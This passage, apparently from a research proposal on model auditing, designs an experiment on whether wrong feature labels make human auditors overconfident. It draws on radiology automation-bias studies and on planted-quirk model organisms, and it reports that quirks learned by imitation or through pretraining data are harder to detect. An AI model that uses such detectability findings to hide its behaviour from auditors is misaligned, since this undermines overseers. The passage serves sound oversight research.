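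Novices could fill out the sample, but the evidence on whether they react like experts is mixed. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers assess 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without AI. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63% both with and without AI. But the study had only three readers at each level of experience, and the very experienced radiologists studied by Dratsch and colleagues were often misled. A sensible compromise would be a large experiment with trained programmers or graduate students and a small crossover study with specialists.

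The time limit matters because labels are meant to save auditors reading time. If auditors have an hour for each model, those without labels can read every example, and the study may miss the labels' main benefit. If they have five minutes, labels should look more useful, but auditors will have less time to catch wrong ones. González and colleagues point out that time pressure also makes people rely more on prior beliefs. The best solution is to randomly assign auditors to a short or a generous limit and record how long they take.

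### Auditors who name features themselves

Auditors without labels will probably make up their own, so the experiment would compare supplied labels with invented ones. This is still useful because auditors outside the laboratory would also make up labels if they had none, but researchers should find out what the invented labels were.

Researchers could ask every auditor to describe the most important features after the final verdict, so that the descriptions can't influence it. They could then score these descriptions in the same way as the supplied labels and compare auditors misled by their own descriptions with auditors misled by supplied labels. If both groups are equally overconfident, the problem is having a wrong idea about a feature, whatever its source, and removing labels would solve little.

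### Planted and natural flaws

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares models before and after training on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes. The training changed the models' activations even on the first few words of unrelated web pages, and simple tools could turn the change into words like "culinary". An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the training's general purpose as an agent that could only chat with the model, and over 30 times better at identifying details. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of these traces but sometimes kept the model from fully learning the behaviour.

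The training method can affect how easy a behaviour is to detect, even when the behaviour is equally common. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted seven training methods so that, with few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The quirks were still much easier to detect in some models than in others. They were often harder to detect when the researchers worked them into the model's original training data, which is closer to how natural flaws arise. They were harder still to detect in models that had learned them by imitating another model's answers. No other pattern held consistently across quirks, detection tools and types of model.

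A label experiment should therefore use several training methods and report the results for each. It should also include a few natural flaws, such as the odd responses that Karvonen and colleagues traced to details of the prompt. Researchers can't be sure they know every natural flaw in a model, so they would have to ask auditors about one particular behaviour instead of whether the model is flawed in general.

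A planted flaw may also have no corresponding feature to label. Szablewski and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their main results because they found so little useful signal in them. Before recruiting participants, researchers should confirm that at least one feature responds to each planted flaw and that suppressing it changes the behaviour. This gives labels a better chance of helping than they would have in a real audit, where the important feature may not exist, so labels that fail to help in the experiment are unlikely to help in practice.

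### Tests of remedies

If wrong labels turn out to make auditors overconfident, the same design can test ways of preventing it.

If auditors see the label only after making a first judgment, they have an opinion of their own to compare with it. In the planned aneurysm trial, for example, junior radiologists record their findings before they see the AI's suggestions. But wrong advice can still influence people who judge first. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points (9.6 among students) when it was wrong. The experiment would also need a group that takes a second look without labels, because people may improve simply by thinking again.

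**Displayed error rates.** Researchers could show auditors a notice that 80% of the labels are right. In the earlier example, this might lower the auditors' confidence from 85% to 76%, their average accuracy. Overconfidence would then average zero, but the auditors would be underconfident by nine points when the label was right and overconfident by 36 points when it was wrong. A general warning doesn't show them which labels to doubt. Bernstein and colleagues told their radiologists roughly how accurate the AI was overall, and the radiologists still followed its mistakes. A score for each label might work better, if the scores are reliable.

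Writing their own explanations made people less impressed by empty technical terms, so writing a label before seeing the supplied one might also help auditors notice what the supplied one leaves out. Any benefit could come from the extra time spent with the examples, though, so a fair comparison group would study them for equally long without writing anything.

**Pointing to the evidence.** When the AI drew a box around the suspicious part of an X-ray, radiologists missed 20.7% of the cancers that it had wrongly called normal, compared with 33.0% when it drew no boxes. Practice may explain some of the difference, because the session with boxes always came last. The equivalent for a feature label would be to highlight the words in each example that support the label, so that auditors can see which examples don't fit.

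A study should test each remedy with both correct and wrong labels, because anything that makes auditors ignore labels will reduce both the harm from wrong ones and the benefit from correct ones. If a remedy halved both effects in the earlier example, accuracy would rise from 40% to 55% with wrong labels but fall from 85% to 77.5% with correct ones. With 80% of labels correct, average accuracy would drop from 76% to 73%. To raise the average in that case, a remedy must gain more than four points with wrong labels for every point it loses with correct ones. A remedy that lowers the average might still be worthwhile if a few confident mistakes do more harm than many small losses.
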